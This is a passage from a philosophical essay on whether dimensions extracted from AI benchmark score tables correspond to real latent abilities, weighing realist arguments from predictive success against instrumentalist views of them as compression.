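Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from the correlations that remain after he subtracts the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that models gain on one kind of task at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce an average of about this size even if there were no trade-offs. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores add up to nearly zero, and a surplus on one benchmark requires a deficit on others. If the five benchmarks have equal remaining variance, the average correlation must then be about −1/4.

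MATH stays positively correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which Krakauer interprets as a split between reasoning and routine execution. The correlation between GSM8K and HumanEval is fairly stable, at 0.41 and 0.32 in the two middle periods. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond falls from 0.92 to 0.13, so one of the two groupings nearly disappears within a year, though with seven models per period the drop could also be noise.

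The first component's weights change little as new models are added. Adding the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 turned the component by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer calls a "Great Rotation", but the cosine between the old and new weights is still 0.99. Removing the same model from the complete data turned the component by 5.6 degrees, so the change mostly reflects one unusual model. On the four older benchmarks, no new model turned the component by more than 0.6 degrees.

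### Changing abilities or changing samples

Realists can accept that the number of dimensions changes. A statistical procedure can detect an ability only if the models in the table differ in it. If a group of rowers all had the same lung capacity, an analysis of their race times would not reveal it as a dimension, even though it affects how fast they row. Similarly, two abilities that always rise together will appear as one dimension until some developer improves one without the other. If reasoning models are the first case of this, a realist should expect a new dimension, and the old single dimension combined two abilities.

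This is a good reply to the objection that real abilities would produce the same number of dimensions everywhere. But if one dimension in 2023 may have been several abilities varying together, then finding one dimension was never good evidence for one ability. The reply therefore fits modest realism better than strong realism, which pairs each dimension with a single ability.

The opposing view is that a dimension only describes how a particular set of models differs on a particular set of tests, so a new set of either gives new dimensions. This explains why the first component is largest when the tests are most alike, why the second is associated with one company, and why researchers disagree about the third. It also explains why old models are a poor guide to new ones in BenchPress. Its weakness is that it doesn't explain the positive manifold, which appears in every one of these samples.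 An instrumentalist who wants an explanation has to look for some other common cause.

Evidence could tell the two views apart if realists said in advance how abilities should separate. For example, they could predict that training for longer reasoning raises scores on MATH and GPQA Diamond relative to MMLU, by amounts that follow from loadings estimated on earlier models. Krakauer's last period has only four models, which is too few to test this. A test would require dozens of reasoning models, all evaluated under the same conditions on benchmarks that are still hard enough to distinguish them.

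## The argument from successful prediction to real abilities

A common reason for believing in things that nobody can observe is that theories about them make correct predictions. Realists can apply the same reasoning to capability dimensions:

1. A few capability dimensions predict performance that played no part in extracting them.
2. This success would be surprising if nothing real corresponded to the dimensions.
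3. Latent abilities explain the success better than any rival does.
4. So latent abilities probably exist.

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its premises make its conclusion probable at most. Even if the conclusion is true, it supports only modest realism about abilities, because the premises don't show that each dimension corresponds to a separate ability.

### Where the argument comes from

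Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that realism is the only account of science that doesn't make its success a miracle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), later realists such as Alan Musgrave relied only on novel predictions, meaning correct predictions of results the theory wasn't built to fit. Anyone can adjust a theory to fit known results, so a good fit needs no deep explanation. But a long record of novel predictions has to be explained, and realists explain it by saying that the theory is at least approximately true.

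Putnam's argument is about mature sciences, which describe in detail how unobservable things such as electrons produce what we observe. Nobody has a comparable account of how a latent ability produces a benchmark score. Researchers have only a short formula that predicts scores, so the argument is weaker here than in physics.

The argument also draws on the common cause principle, which Hans Reichenbach formulated in 1956. If two things occur together more often than expected by chance and neither causes the other, we should look for something that causes both. When every lamp in a house goes out at once, a power cut is a better guess than a dozen bulbs failing together. Once we control for the common cause, the correlation should disappear, as local independence requires. A high score on one benchmark doesn't cause a high score on another, so the principle applies to the positive manifold.

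Exploratory factor analysis is a procedure based on this principle. Researchers start from correlations and propose latent variables that would explain them, without specifying the factors in advance. This is a form of abduction, or reasoning from a fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. On this view, factors are rudimentary hypotheses about real causes, which researchers still have to test by other methods. Ruan and colleagues' principal components aren't hypotheses of this kind, so a realist who takes them as signs of common causes has to argue for that separately.

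Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, points out that evidence underdetermines the factor model, meaning that incompatible versions of it fit the same evidence. One kind of underdetermination is easy to calculate. Suppose one factor accounts for the correlations among K benchmarks, and every pair has a correlation of r. Two different sets of positions on the factor can then satisfy all the model's equations, and the correlation between the two sets can be as low as

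2Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r) − 1

With four benchmarks that correlate at r = 0.5, the correlation between two equally good assignments of factor scores can be as low as 0.6, so they can rank the AI models quite differently. With 12 benchmarks and r = 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, the minimum is 0.94, and the ambiguity hardly matters. More benchmarks therefore help to fix where each AI model stands on a factor, but they don't identify what the factor is.

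Borsboom and colleagues argue that latent variable models need realism to make sense. One reason they give is that such models allow for mistakes. If a researcher estimates that John is more intelligent than Jane, the model also implies some probability that this order is wrong, which it couldn't be if neither had a true position. They also argue that an instrumentalist has no principled reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

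Neither argument shows that capability dimensions correspond to abilities. Forecasters prefer some weights because those weights predict better, which is a good reason whether or not the dimensions correspond to abilities. An estimate can also be wrong without being about a hidden property. On average, models in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table have scores on only 31 of 133 benchmarks. An estimate of a model's mean score across all 133 could be badly off, but the correct value is just the mean that a complete set of tests would give.

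Borsboom and colleagues also object, following Maxwell, that instrumentalism does not explain why the predictions succeed. This objection is harder to answer than their other one, and it is the concern behind premise 2.

### Which predictions count

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from being adjusted to fit it (accommodation). William Whewell thought a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that it doesn't matter whether the theory or the data came first, and that theories proposed before the data seem better because people usually had other reasons for proposing them.

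Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodating known data is a problem when it leads to overfitting, which happens when a curve follows the random errors in the data as well as the real trend. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Penny Predictor forms her theory after seeing part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data first. If we know nothing else about their methods, Penny's success is evidence that she hasn't overfitted, and we have no such evidence about Annie. How they found their theories doesn't matter if they propose the same one, or if we can inspect both theories and weigh their fit against their complexity, as Forster and Sober's work on simplicity allows.

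By this standard, predicting hidden cells is a respectable test. The hidden scores aren't used in the fit, so a method that had fitted noise would predict them badly. The test gives less protection against chance results that come from the researchers' choices. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses a study that looked for correlations between many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and later traits such as nail-biting. With so many possible pairs, some high correlations were likely to arise by chance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran the same risk when they chose among 84 combinations of method and scale. However, luck probably explains little of their result, since quite different methods did about equally well.

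A more serious limitation is that hidden cells come from the same models and benchmarks as the visible ones. Suppose coding and mathematics scores correlate only because every developer in the table trains for both. Coding scores would then predict hidden mathematics scores well, but the prediction would fail for a new model whose developer neglected mathematics. Testing predictions on stronger or future models can expose a pattern that holds only in one collection of models.

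The philosopher Mario Alai lists three conditions that make a successful prediction stronger evidence for a theory: the result wasn't needed to build the theory, it was improbable beforehand, and it differs in kind from the data behind the theory. Ruan and colleagues' preregistered predictions for newer models clearly meet the first condition. Their predictions of agent performance come closest to meeting the third, since the capability dimensions came from simpler tests, but these predictions were checked on very few held-out models. The second condition is the hardest to meet because once we know that most benchmark scores rise together, a strong model's good result on another test isn't improbable.

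There is also some direct evidence that overfitting doesn't explain their results. Ruan and colleagues selected 12 of the 47 models used for fitting, based only on their positions on the capability dimensions, and refitted the curves for mathematical word problems. The new curves predicted larger models' scores about as well as the originals. Random selections gave clearly larger errors, so the result depends on choosing models that cover the range well. Still, if the original curves had mainly fitted noise, refitting them without three-quarters of the data would probably have made the predictions worse.

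Another philosopher, John Worrall, distinguishes between using data to fill in a detail of a theory and using data to test the theory, which helps show what these predictions support. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but physicists can calculate it from the light and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. Those bands support the theory with that wavelength only if we already have reason to accept the wave theory. If physicists then use the same wavelength to predict the result of a new experiment, and the prediction is correct, the result supports the wave theory itself.

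In an observational scaling law, the weights and the intercept are like the wavelength, in that researchers set them using weaker models' scores. When the formula then correctly predicts stronger models' scores, this supports the general claim that performance on the task is a smooth function of a few numbers. That claim is substantial and could have been false, but it is not about abilities.

Prediction can even have a disadvantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that researchers are less likely to have manipulated data in a hypothesis's favour if the data were available before the hypothesis. Researchers who publish a forecast and later collect the scores themselves could bias the scores towards it. Ruan and colleagues released their code and data, so others can check the scores.

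Premise 1 is therefore well supported for the base models of 2024, and less so for agents and reasoning models. But no outcome of the debate about prediction and accommodation would favour realism. Hitchcock and Sober ask which theory will predict better. Dellsén writes of "correct" hypotheses, and notes that anti-realists can read "correct" as "reliable as an instrument".

### Success without abilities

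Premise 2 is ambiguous because "nothing real" can mean two things. If it means that the scores have no pattern, the premise is plainly true. When benchmarks vary independently, a model's coding score doesn't help predict its history score, and no method can do better in the long run than guessing each benchmark's average. But instrumentalists accept that there is a pattern. If "nothing real" means only that there are no latent abilities, successful prediction need not be surprising, because other real things, such as model size or shared training text, could connect the scores.

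Two coin examples help show how much less surprising a correct prediction is once we know the pattern. In Patrick Maher's example, one person watches 99 tosses, writes down the apparently random results and guesses that the next will be heads. Another person writes down the same list of 100 results before the first toss and is right about the first 99. We would trust only the second person's guess about the last toss. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method. Marc Lange changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. Anyone can then see how to continue the sequence, so it makes little difference whether a person wrote the list in advance.

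Benchmark scores are more like Lange's tosses. The positive manifold is visible in almost every table, so someone who expects a strong model to do well on another test is continuing an obvious pattern. Predicting the exact score is harder, and the small errors show that the pattern is quite precise. But the main thing to explain is why the scores are positively correlated at all, and that correlation gives realists much the same reason to posit latent abilities whether or not anyone has published a forecast.

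False theories have also made successful predictions. Ptolemaic astronomy, in which planets move on small circles carried round by larger ones, made some correct novel predictions although no such circles exist. The circles captured real regularities in how the planets appear from Earth, but these arise because the planets, including Earth, orbit the Sun. Capability dimensions might likewise capture a real regularity in scores without representing its cause.

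Some realists respond that predictive success confirms only the parts of a theory that produced it, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls selective realism. This gives little help to realists about latent abilities, because calculating a predicted score requires only the components, the fitted weights and the logistic curve. One can do the calculation without assuming that an ability causes anything. Realists add the causal claim afterwards to explain why the calculation works.

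Leconte draws a weaker conclusion from predictive success, that some part of the theory is true but we don't know which. I think premise 2 can support only about that much here, namely that something real connects the scores, which may or may not be an ability.

### Three hypotheses and one success

The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3, the claim that this something is a latent ability. Jarrett Leplin's version of the no-miracles argument shows why rival theories matter so much. For Leplin, a result supports a theory in the required way only if no other available theory gives a good reason to expect it. If two incompatible theories both predict a result, at least one of them is false and succeeded for some reason other than its truth. The other may have succeeded for a similar reason.

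A calculation with invented numbers makes this more precise. There are three hypotheses about a score matrix: latent abilities connect the scores, some rival structure connects them, or nothing does. Each has a probability of one third before any predictions. A test of the dimensions would succeed with probability 0.9 under either of the first two hypotheses and 0.1 under the third.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of success | Product | Probability after success |
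|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent abilities | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |
| Rival structure | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 47% |
| No structure | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 5% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which divides each product by the sum of all three, here 0.633. Success raises the probability of latent abilities from 33% to 47%, so it is evidence for them. But it is equally strong evidence for the rival hypothesis, and both become more probable only because the third becomes less probable.

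If someone leaves out the rival hypothesis and gives each of the other two a prior probability of one half, the same success raises the probability of latent abilities to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. This may be why the argument from prediction seems so strong. People can easily mistake a good argument against there being no structure at all for a good argument that the abilities are real.

More successes of the same kind don't help distinguish latent abilities from the rival hypothesis. After ten independent successes, the probability of no structure is practically zero, and latent abilities and the rival have 50% each. A realist needs a result that is more likely under latent abilities than under the rival. Suppose that, after the first success, researchers observe a result with a probability of 0.9 under latent abilities, 0.3 under the rival and 0.1 under no structure. The probability of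 latent abilities then rises from 47% to 74%, and the rival's falls to 25%.

The equal starting probabilities are also open to question. Magnus and Callender, cited in Barnes's (2022) *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, object that we lack information about how often proposed theories are true. If latent abilities start at 10%, the rival at 60% and no structure at 30%, predictive success raises the probability of latent abilities only to 14% and that of the rival to 82%. Neither set of starting values comes from data. Whatever the values, success leaves the ratio between latent abilities and the rival unchanged if both predict it equally well.

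The 0.9 for latent abilities may also be too high. Abilities could be real but so numerous that a few dimensions predict badly, or they could combine in ways that a weighted sum can't represent. Success is very probable only if the abilities are few and combine roughly as a weighted sum, which modest realism doesn't require. If modest realism gives success a probability of 0.5, the products become 0.167, 0.300 and 0.033, and the probability of latent abilities after success is 33%, the same as its prior probability. A vaguely described rival would lose support in the same way.

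Predictive success alone can't establish premise 3. The realist needs other evidence or a reason, such as simplicity, to prefer latent abilities.

### From many models to one

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is about what makes AI models differ from one another. Saying that a particular model solved a problem because of its general ability requires a further argument.

The case of the rowers with equal lung capacity has a more extreme version. Suppose every language model in a table has the same ability to understand written English, and none could answer any question without it. Principal components analysis starts by subtracting each benchmark's average. If the ability adds 30 points to every model's score, it also adds 30 points to the average, so the subtraction removes it. A factor model based on correlations can't detect it either, so the ability produces no dimension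 even though every right answer depends on it.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. In the imagined table, ability in English exists but doesn't vary, so the scores can't show whether a test of English meets the second condition. To find out, researchers would have to add models with a weaker grasp of English.

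A model's position on a dimension can change even when the model does not, because the position depends partly on the other models. Borsboom gives the example of John, whose position on a general intelligence factor is 1. On the usual scale, this means only that he is one standard deviation above the population average, ahead of 84% of people. His position could fall to 0 because he became less intelligent or because everyone else improved. Similarly, an older AI model's position drops if researchers add stronger models to the table and recalculate the components.

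Borsboom thinks such relative positions can still be causes and compares them to places in a race. Finishing first earned Vincenzo Nibali the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France, but he could have finished second just because another rider was faster. On this reading, if everyone except John died, the term "general intelligence factor" would no longer refer to anything, because it describes differences between people. Borsboom doesn't find the reading attractive, since psychologists who look for the neural basis of personality clearly mean something inside each person. But he argues that the statistical model doesn't require such a thing inside each person.

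Borsboom and colleagues imagine how Einstein would continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. General intelligence explains why he does better on such tests than most people, but it isn't one of the steps he takes to reach the answer.

A language model's answer also comes from a sequence of internal steps, and researchers have begun to identify some of them. Freiesleben notes that most results so far concern narrow matters, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that evidence for a general reasoning mechanism is still fragmentary. A realist therefore can't yet point to anything inside a model that corresponds to its position on the first dimension, though the evidence doesn't rule out such a mechanism.

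Two systems with the same position may also work quite differently. Molenaar and colleagues simulated people whose scores followed different factor models over time, with one factor for some, two for others and so on. When they compared these people at a single moment, a model with only one or two factors fitted very well, even when most of the people had a different structure. If the same can happen with AI models, a good low-dimensional fit across a table of scores isn't evidence that each AI model in it has a low-dimensional structure.

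### Testing one model as it changes

Researchers have to test one person repeatedly to find the structure within that person. They can then fit a factor model to those scores and check whether its factors match the ones that distinguish people from one another. The factors might match for something like mood. For other traits, each person might have a different structure, or the trait might be so stable that the variation in a person's scores is mostly measurement error. Borsboom and colleagues find it slightly embarrassing that psychologists can't say with confidence which is true of intelligence.

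Some of this is easier with language models. To find out how often a person would get a question right, psychologists would have to erase the person's memory after each attempt. With a language model, researchers only need to start a new session. Freiesleben points out that extra tests are also much easier to give to a language model than to human participants. But repeating a test on a finished model reveals only the randomness in its answers, because its weights, and therefore its abilities, stay the same.

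Training changes a model's abilities. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and researchers could run the same benchmarks on a hundred of them. Each row of the resulting score matrix would be the same model at a different stage of training. If the matrix's dimensions had roughly the same loadings as those from a matrix of different models, this would be evidence that the same abilities explain both the differences between models and the changes in one model during training. Ruan and colleagues' comparisons within families don't provide this evidence, because the small and large members of a family are separate models.

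The analysis would have to account for almost every score rising during training. If we measure two children every year, their heights will be correlated because both are growing, even if they have never met. Similarly, the first component of a table of checkpoint scores would be large even if each skill improved independently. Researchers would need to study the fluctuations around the general rise or, better, change the training themselves.

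Suppose the loadings across models are 15 for arithmetic, 10 for coding and 5 for history, as in the invented table at the start. If extra mathematical training raises one model's arithmetic score by 6 points solely by increasing an ability that all three tests depend on, its coding score should rise by 4 points and its history score by 2. If only arithmetic improves, the training has affected something narrower. One such result wouldn't refute a general ability, since some training may teach only arithmetic. But if no kind of training ever raised the three scores in these proportions, the dimension would describe differences among models rather than a cause of this model's scores.

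Checkpoints also allow a more direct test: comparing a partly trained large model with a finished small one that has the same position on every capability dimension. In Borsboom and colleagues' terms, the two should be exchangeable, just as a child and an adult of the same height should be able to reach the same shelf. If the large model does much better on a new task, the dimensions have missed something that matters for that task. If the two perform equally well on many kinds of tasks, the realist has evidence that a position on the dimensions means the same thing within one model's training as it does across models. However, training could also produce that match by improving many small abilities together.

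## The case for treating the dimensions as compression

Someone who doubts that latent abilities explain successful prediction can propose another cause, such as model size. An instrumentalist can instead deny that a formula's success is any reason to believe in a cause behind the scores. Three arguments support this position. One is philosophical and concerns how much belief success can justify. The other two are technical and concern why simple models predict well and why large tables compress.

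### Believing only in the scores

Bas van Fraassen proposed the best-known version of the philosophical argument in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Scientists who accept a theory need to believe only that it is empirically adequate, so physicists can use a theory of electrons to design experiments without having an opinion on whether electrons exist.

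Someone can accept an observational scaling law by believing only that it predicts scores roughly correctly. Also believing in latent abilities wouldn't change any of the predictions, so on this view the predictions give no reason to add that belief.

A principal component is a weighted sum of scores, so taking the formula literally commits a researcher only to scores and arithmetic. A factor model also includes something unobserved. Van Fraassen wants people to read theories literally, so he wouldn't treat "factor" as shorthand for a pattern in the scores. Under his modest instrumentalism, researchers could use the model while staying agnostic about whether the factor exists.

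A formula is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable that actually happens, including what nobody ever observes. A formula that fits the known data would also have to be right about the many empty cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table and about models that don't exist yet. Van Fraassen admits that believing a formula is empirically adequate goes far beyond the evidence. He denies that anyone who believes this must also believe the whole theory, because taking one risk doesn't oblige a person to take a larger one.

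Strictly speaking, no capability formula is empirically adequate, because they all mispredict scores by several points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests avoiding this problem by letting acceptance come in degrees. A researcher can then mostly accept a formula that gets most scores nearly right.

Van Fraassen also answers the no-miracles argument by comparing theories to competing species. Theories that predict badly are discarded, so we shouldn't be surprised that the survivors predict well. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's choice among 84 combinations of method and scale was a small competition of this kind. But competition explains only why we end up with a successful method, not why one existed to be found, since all 84 combinations would have failed if benchmark scores had no pattern.

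Realists have a further reply, which is that a sum of scores can still track a cause. Suppose eight benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.5 because one shared cause affects them all equally, and each also has its own independent error. The correlation between their average and the cause is then

√(8 × 0.5/(1 + 7 × 0.5)) = 0.94

The average is calculated from scores, but it is also an excellent measure of their shared cause, just as the average of eight mediocre thermometers is a good measure of temperature. So the fact that components are sums is evidence neither against realism nor for it, because the result is 0.94 whether the shared cause is an ability, the model's size or something in the training data.

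The realist can ask why the scores compress so well, if not because of abilities. Van Fraassen thinks science doesn't have to answer every such question. He treats an explanation as an answer to a question that interests somebody in a particular context, and he thinks a theory can explain well and still be false. Bohr's theory explained the hydrogen atom, but nobody now thinks it is true. He also warns that all the explanations people have thought of may be false, including the best one.

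Another of van Fraassen's objections applies to the earlier calculation with three hypotheses, in which a successful prediction left latent abilities and a rival structure at 47% each. A realist who then raised the probability of latent abilities to 60% because they explain the success better would break the rules of probability, since the calculation already accounts for the success. The realist could instead give latent abilities a higher probability from the start, perhaps because one general ability is a simpler hypothesis than many separate causes, but van Fraassen calls it absurd to think that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

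There is some evidence that people overrate simple explanations. In a 2007 experiment by Lombrozo, which the encyclopedia describes, participants decided whether a patient's symptoms came from one disease or a combination of two. Most chose the combination only when told it was ten times as common as the single disease. People may find "one general ability" appealing for the same reason.

Forecasters do have a practical reason to care why scores correlate, even though this doesn't show that the cause is an ability. The philosopher Gideon Rosen points out that our evidence fits two hypotheses equally well: that a theory is adequate to all observable phenomena, and that it is adequate only to those observed so far. Anyone who uses a formula to predict the scores of a new developer's first model relies on the first hypothesis. The formula may fail there if scores correlate only because developers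 train on similar data, but it may still work if a general ability is responsible.

Van Fraassen's argument shows at most that realism is optional. His view concerns the aim of science, and he doesn't claim that believing in unobservable things is irrational. The comparison with electrons is also imperfect, because researchers who have an open model can print out all its weights and every intermediate result of its calculations. A latent ability, if there is one, is presumably a pattern in those numbers, so researchers may be able to investigate directly whether it exists.

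### Why a false model can predict better

Models with few dimensions may predict well partly because they are simple. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that a simple model can predict better than a more complicated one even when the complicated one is true. The complicated model can overfit, because each extra parameter that researchers estimate gives it more room to fit random error.

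Suppose that AI models' scores on some task, measured from the average, depend on two dimensions:

score = 1 × u₁ + 0.3 × u₂ + error

The dimensions u₁ and u₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The error also has variance 1. Two researchers know the values of u₁ and u₂ for n models, and each estimates weights from those models' scores by least squares, with no intercept. One uses both dimensions, while the other uses only u₁, which makes her model of the scores false because u₂ also affects them.

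Both then predict the score of a new AI model. Nobody can predict the error term, which adds 1 to everyone's expected squared error. These are the amounts that each approach adds on top:

- Two dimensions: 2/(n − 3)
- One dimension: 0.09 + 1.09/(n − 2)

The first amount is the error from estimating two weights from noisy scores, and it shrinks towards zero as n grows. With one dimension, leaving out u₂ adds an error of 0.3² = 0.09 however large n is. The rest is the error from estimating the one remaining weight. The 1.09 is the error variance plus the variation from u₂, which now acts as additional noise.

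| Models used for fitting | One dimension (false) | Two dimensions (true) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.272 | 0.400 |
| 14 | 0.181 | 0.182 |
| 40 | 0.119 | 0.054 |

With eight models, the false model predicts clearly better. At 14 the two are practically equal, and from 15 on the true model wins.

The two formulas also imply that leaving out the second dimension improves predictions whenever the square of its weight is less than 1/(n − 3). With eight models, this means a weight below 0.45. With 40 models, the limit is 0.16, and with 84 it is 0.11. The best number of dimensions for prediction therefore depends partly on how many models there are. An instrumentalist can say the same of BenchPress's two dimensions, since some benchmarks in that table have scores from only eight models. These limits don't apply exactly to BenchPress, because it has to estimate the dimensions as well as the weights.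 It also penalises large values of both, which makes including a second dimension less harmful to predictions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos made a similar trade-off in the rival method, which predicts a benchmark from the few most strongly correlated with it. Any two benchmarks often have only five to twelve models in common, so a single regression on several benchmarks would risk overfitting. They instead fitted a separate regression for each of the other benchmarks and averaged the predictions, giving more weight to regressions that fitted better. This method roughly matched BenchPress's accuracy, even though it is implausible that a coding score, for example, really depends on just one other benchmark.

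A realist can point out that the false model's advantage is temporary. By 40 models, the true model has less than half the false one's excess error. Repeating the count of dimensions as score tables grow would therefore help. If the best number of dimensions keeps rising, the low counts so far came from a shortage of data. If it stays at two or three with several times as many models, that becomes a poor explanation.

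The one-dimensional model in the example is false because it omits u₂, but it correctly includes u₁, which affects the scores. Because the two dimensions are independent, the model's estimate of u₁'s weight is also right on average. The example therefore counts against strong realism, which requires the correct number of abilities, but it gives a modest realist no reason to doubt that the dimension we find tracks an ability.

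But this example assumes that u₁ is a cause, and the formulas would be the same if u₁ were merely correlated with whatever produces the scores. The formulas also don't explain why one dimension predicts well. If the weight of u₁ were zero, a model using it alone would predict worse than guessing the average every time. Simplicity helps explain why two dimensions predict better than ten, but not why benchmark scores have so much in common that two are enough.

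### Do large tables compress anyway?

A mathematical result seems to explain the predictive success of low-dimensional models without invoking abilities. Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, ask why tables of film ratings, medical records and genetic data all compress well. The rank of a table is the smallest number of dimensions needed to reproduce every entry exactly. Each dimension assigns a number to each row and a loading to each column, and an entry is the sum, over the dimensions, of its row's number times its column's loading. A table is approximately low-rank if some table of much lower rank is close to it in every entry.

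According to Udell and Townsend, low rank can appear without any underlying physical reason. They call their theorem bad news for the common explanation that low rank reflects a few underlying kinds of thing, such as a few genres that account for people's taste in films. If they are right about tables in general, we might learn nothing about AI models from finding two dimensions in a table of benchmark scores.

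In their theorem, every row and every column has a list of N hidden features, where N may be very large. Each entry is a smooth function f of the row's features and the column's features. ("Smooth" here includes a limit on how fast the function's derivatives can grow, and the features must stay within a bounded region.) The proof first expands f as a Taylor series, which turns each entry into a sum of products of two extremely long lists of numbers. It then uses a standard result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, to replace the long lists with much shorter ones while hardly changing the sums. For a table with m rows and n columns, some table of rank at most

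r = 8 × ln(m + n + 1) × (1 + 2(Cᵤ + Cᵥ + 1)/ε)²

If a function f of hidden features generates the entries of a table, a table with fewer dimensions can approximate the original in every cell. No entry differs by more than ε times the largest absolute value of f, where ε can be any number between 0 and 1. The number of dimensions needed grows at most with the logarithm of the table's size, so a huge table needs few dimensions relative to its size. The constants in this bound, Cᵤ and Cᵥ, depend on the function and the hidden features, but not on the size of the table.

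The theorem puts no constraint on a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Such a table can't have a rank above 84, and the theorem's bound is higher than that even in the most favourable case, where both constants are zero and ε is almost 1, so that an error may be nearly as large as the highest possible score. Since ln(218) is about 5.38, the bound in that case is 8 × 5.38 × 9, or about 388. If the approximation has to be within five points on a scale of 100, ε is 0.05 and the bound rises to about 72,400. Udell and Townsend remark that the theorem is only interesting for sufficiently large tables. At five-point accuracy, even with both constants at zero, that would take about 171,000 models, each tested on 171,000 benchmarks.

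The constants are also large. In *When big data actually are low-rank*, Budzinskiy (2024) found that both exceed N to the power N, where N is the number of hidden features. With three features, each is above 27, and with ten, each is above ten billion. He accepted the proof but rejected the claim that the rank grows slowly no matter how many genres or topics generate the data, because more genres mean larger constants. He derived a version whose bound grows exponentially with N, which is slower than N to the power N, but he could not remove the dependence on N.

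Budzinskiy found narrower classes of tables for which the bound doesn't depend on the number of hidden features. In the simplest, each entry is the sum of products of the row's and the column's features, which is the form that multidimensional item response models give to the log odds of a correct answer. The bound is 9 × ln(3mn)/ε², where ε measures the error relative to the largest feature lists. For an 84 by 133 table, it is at least 94, which still exceeds the maximum possible rank of 84. With ε at 0.1, the bound starts to constrain square tables at about 19,000 rows. For a table with 100,000 rows and columns, it allows a rank of 21,713, which is low compared with 100,000 but far more than a handful of dimensions.

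The theorem also assumes that a smooth function of hidden features produced the table. Low rank therefore doesn't follow "whatever produced the table", although people sometimes summarise the result that way, and the theorem can't be an argument that hidden features don't exist. If it applied, it would only show that we may find fewer dimensions than there are features. Udell and Townsend do prove one statement about every square table, but its permitted error is proportional to the spectral norm, a measure of the table's overall size. For a 100 by 100 table in which every score is 50, the spectral norm is 5,000, so with ε at 0.1 the approximation could be wrong by 500 points.

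Their numerical experiment supports the instrumentalist less than it at first appears to. They gave each row and column 1,000 hidden features, chosen as a random point on a sphere, and calculated each entry from the distance between the row's point and the column's point. Tables of fairly low rank came close to the result. However, random points in 1,000 dimensions are nearly all the same distance apart, so the entries cluster around 0.135, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. The loosest tolerance in the experiment was 0.03, so a table with 0.135 in every cell would already meet it almost everywhere.

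Principal component analysis is a stricter test because it first subtracts each column's average. Doing this to an 84 by 133 table of this kind would leave something close to random noise, and the first component would explain only about 4% of the variance. In Ruan and colleagues' data, it explains nearly 80%, though with only eight benchmarks. Tables don't compress that much for mathematical reasons alone, so the realist is right to ask for another explanation.

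### Capability terms without causes

In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett takes a middle view. He argues that a pattern in data is real if people can use it to describe or predict the data more briefly than by listing them, whether or not the pattern corresponds to a separate cause.

Freiesleben proposes another way to talk about capabilities without believing in causes inside the model. He adopts the concept of a nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. Such a network is a set of theoretical terms connected to one another and to observations by testable relations. On this account, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the network and doesn't have to refer to a particular thing inside a person or a machine.

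Researchers would draw up the network before building any benchmarks. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would then build a benchmark for each task and check that its questions are representative and independent of the models' training. Two benchmarks built by different people for the same task should also agree.

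A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on the reasoning tasks. Researchers then test whether this score has the relations the network predicts, such as correlating with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If the relations hold, Freiesleben concludes that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

This is stricter than the usual practice, in which researchers extract a dimension and then name it from its loadings. Polo and colleagues named their "reasoning" skill this way, and no result could have shown the name to be wrong. Researchers using a network make their predictions first, so the data can contradict them. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four narrower abilities from research on human intelligence and failed, which looks like an early contradiction of this kind. Freiesleben expects that the network for language models may have to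 differ from the human one.

Freiesleben prefers this account to Borsboom's, which requires the attribute to exist and to cause differences in the scores. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Inferring such an attribute from behaviour takes particularly strong evidence, which he argues realists have to supply. Without it, a strict follower of Borsboom might conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities at all and that we should keep terms like "reasoning" for humans. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because the terms help people describe, predict and evaluate what language models do.

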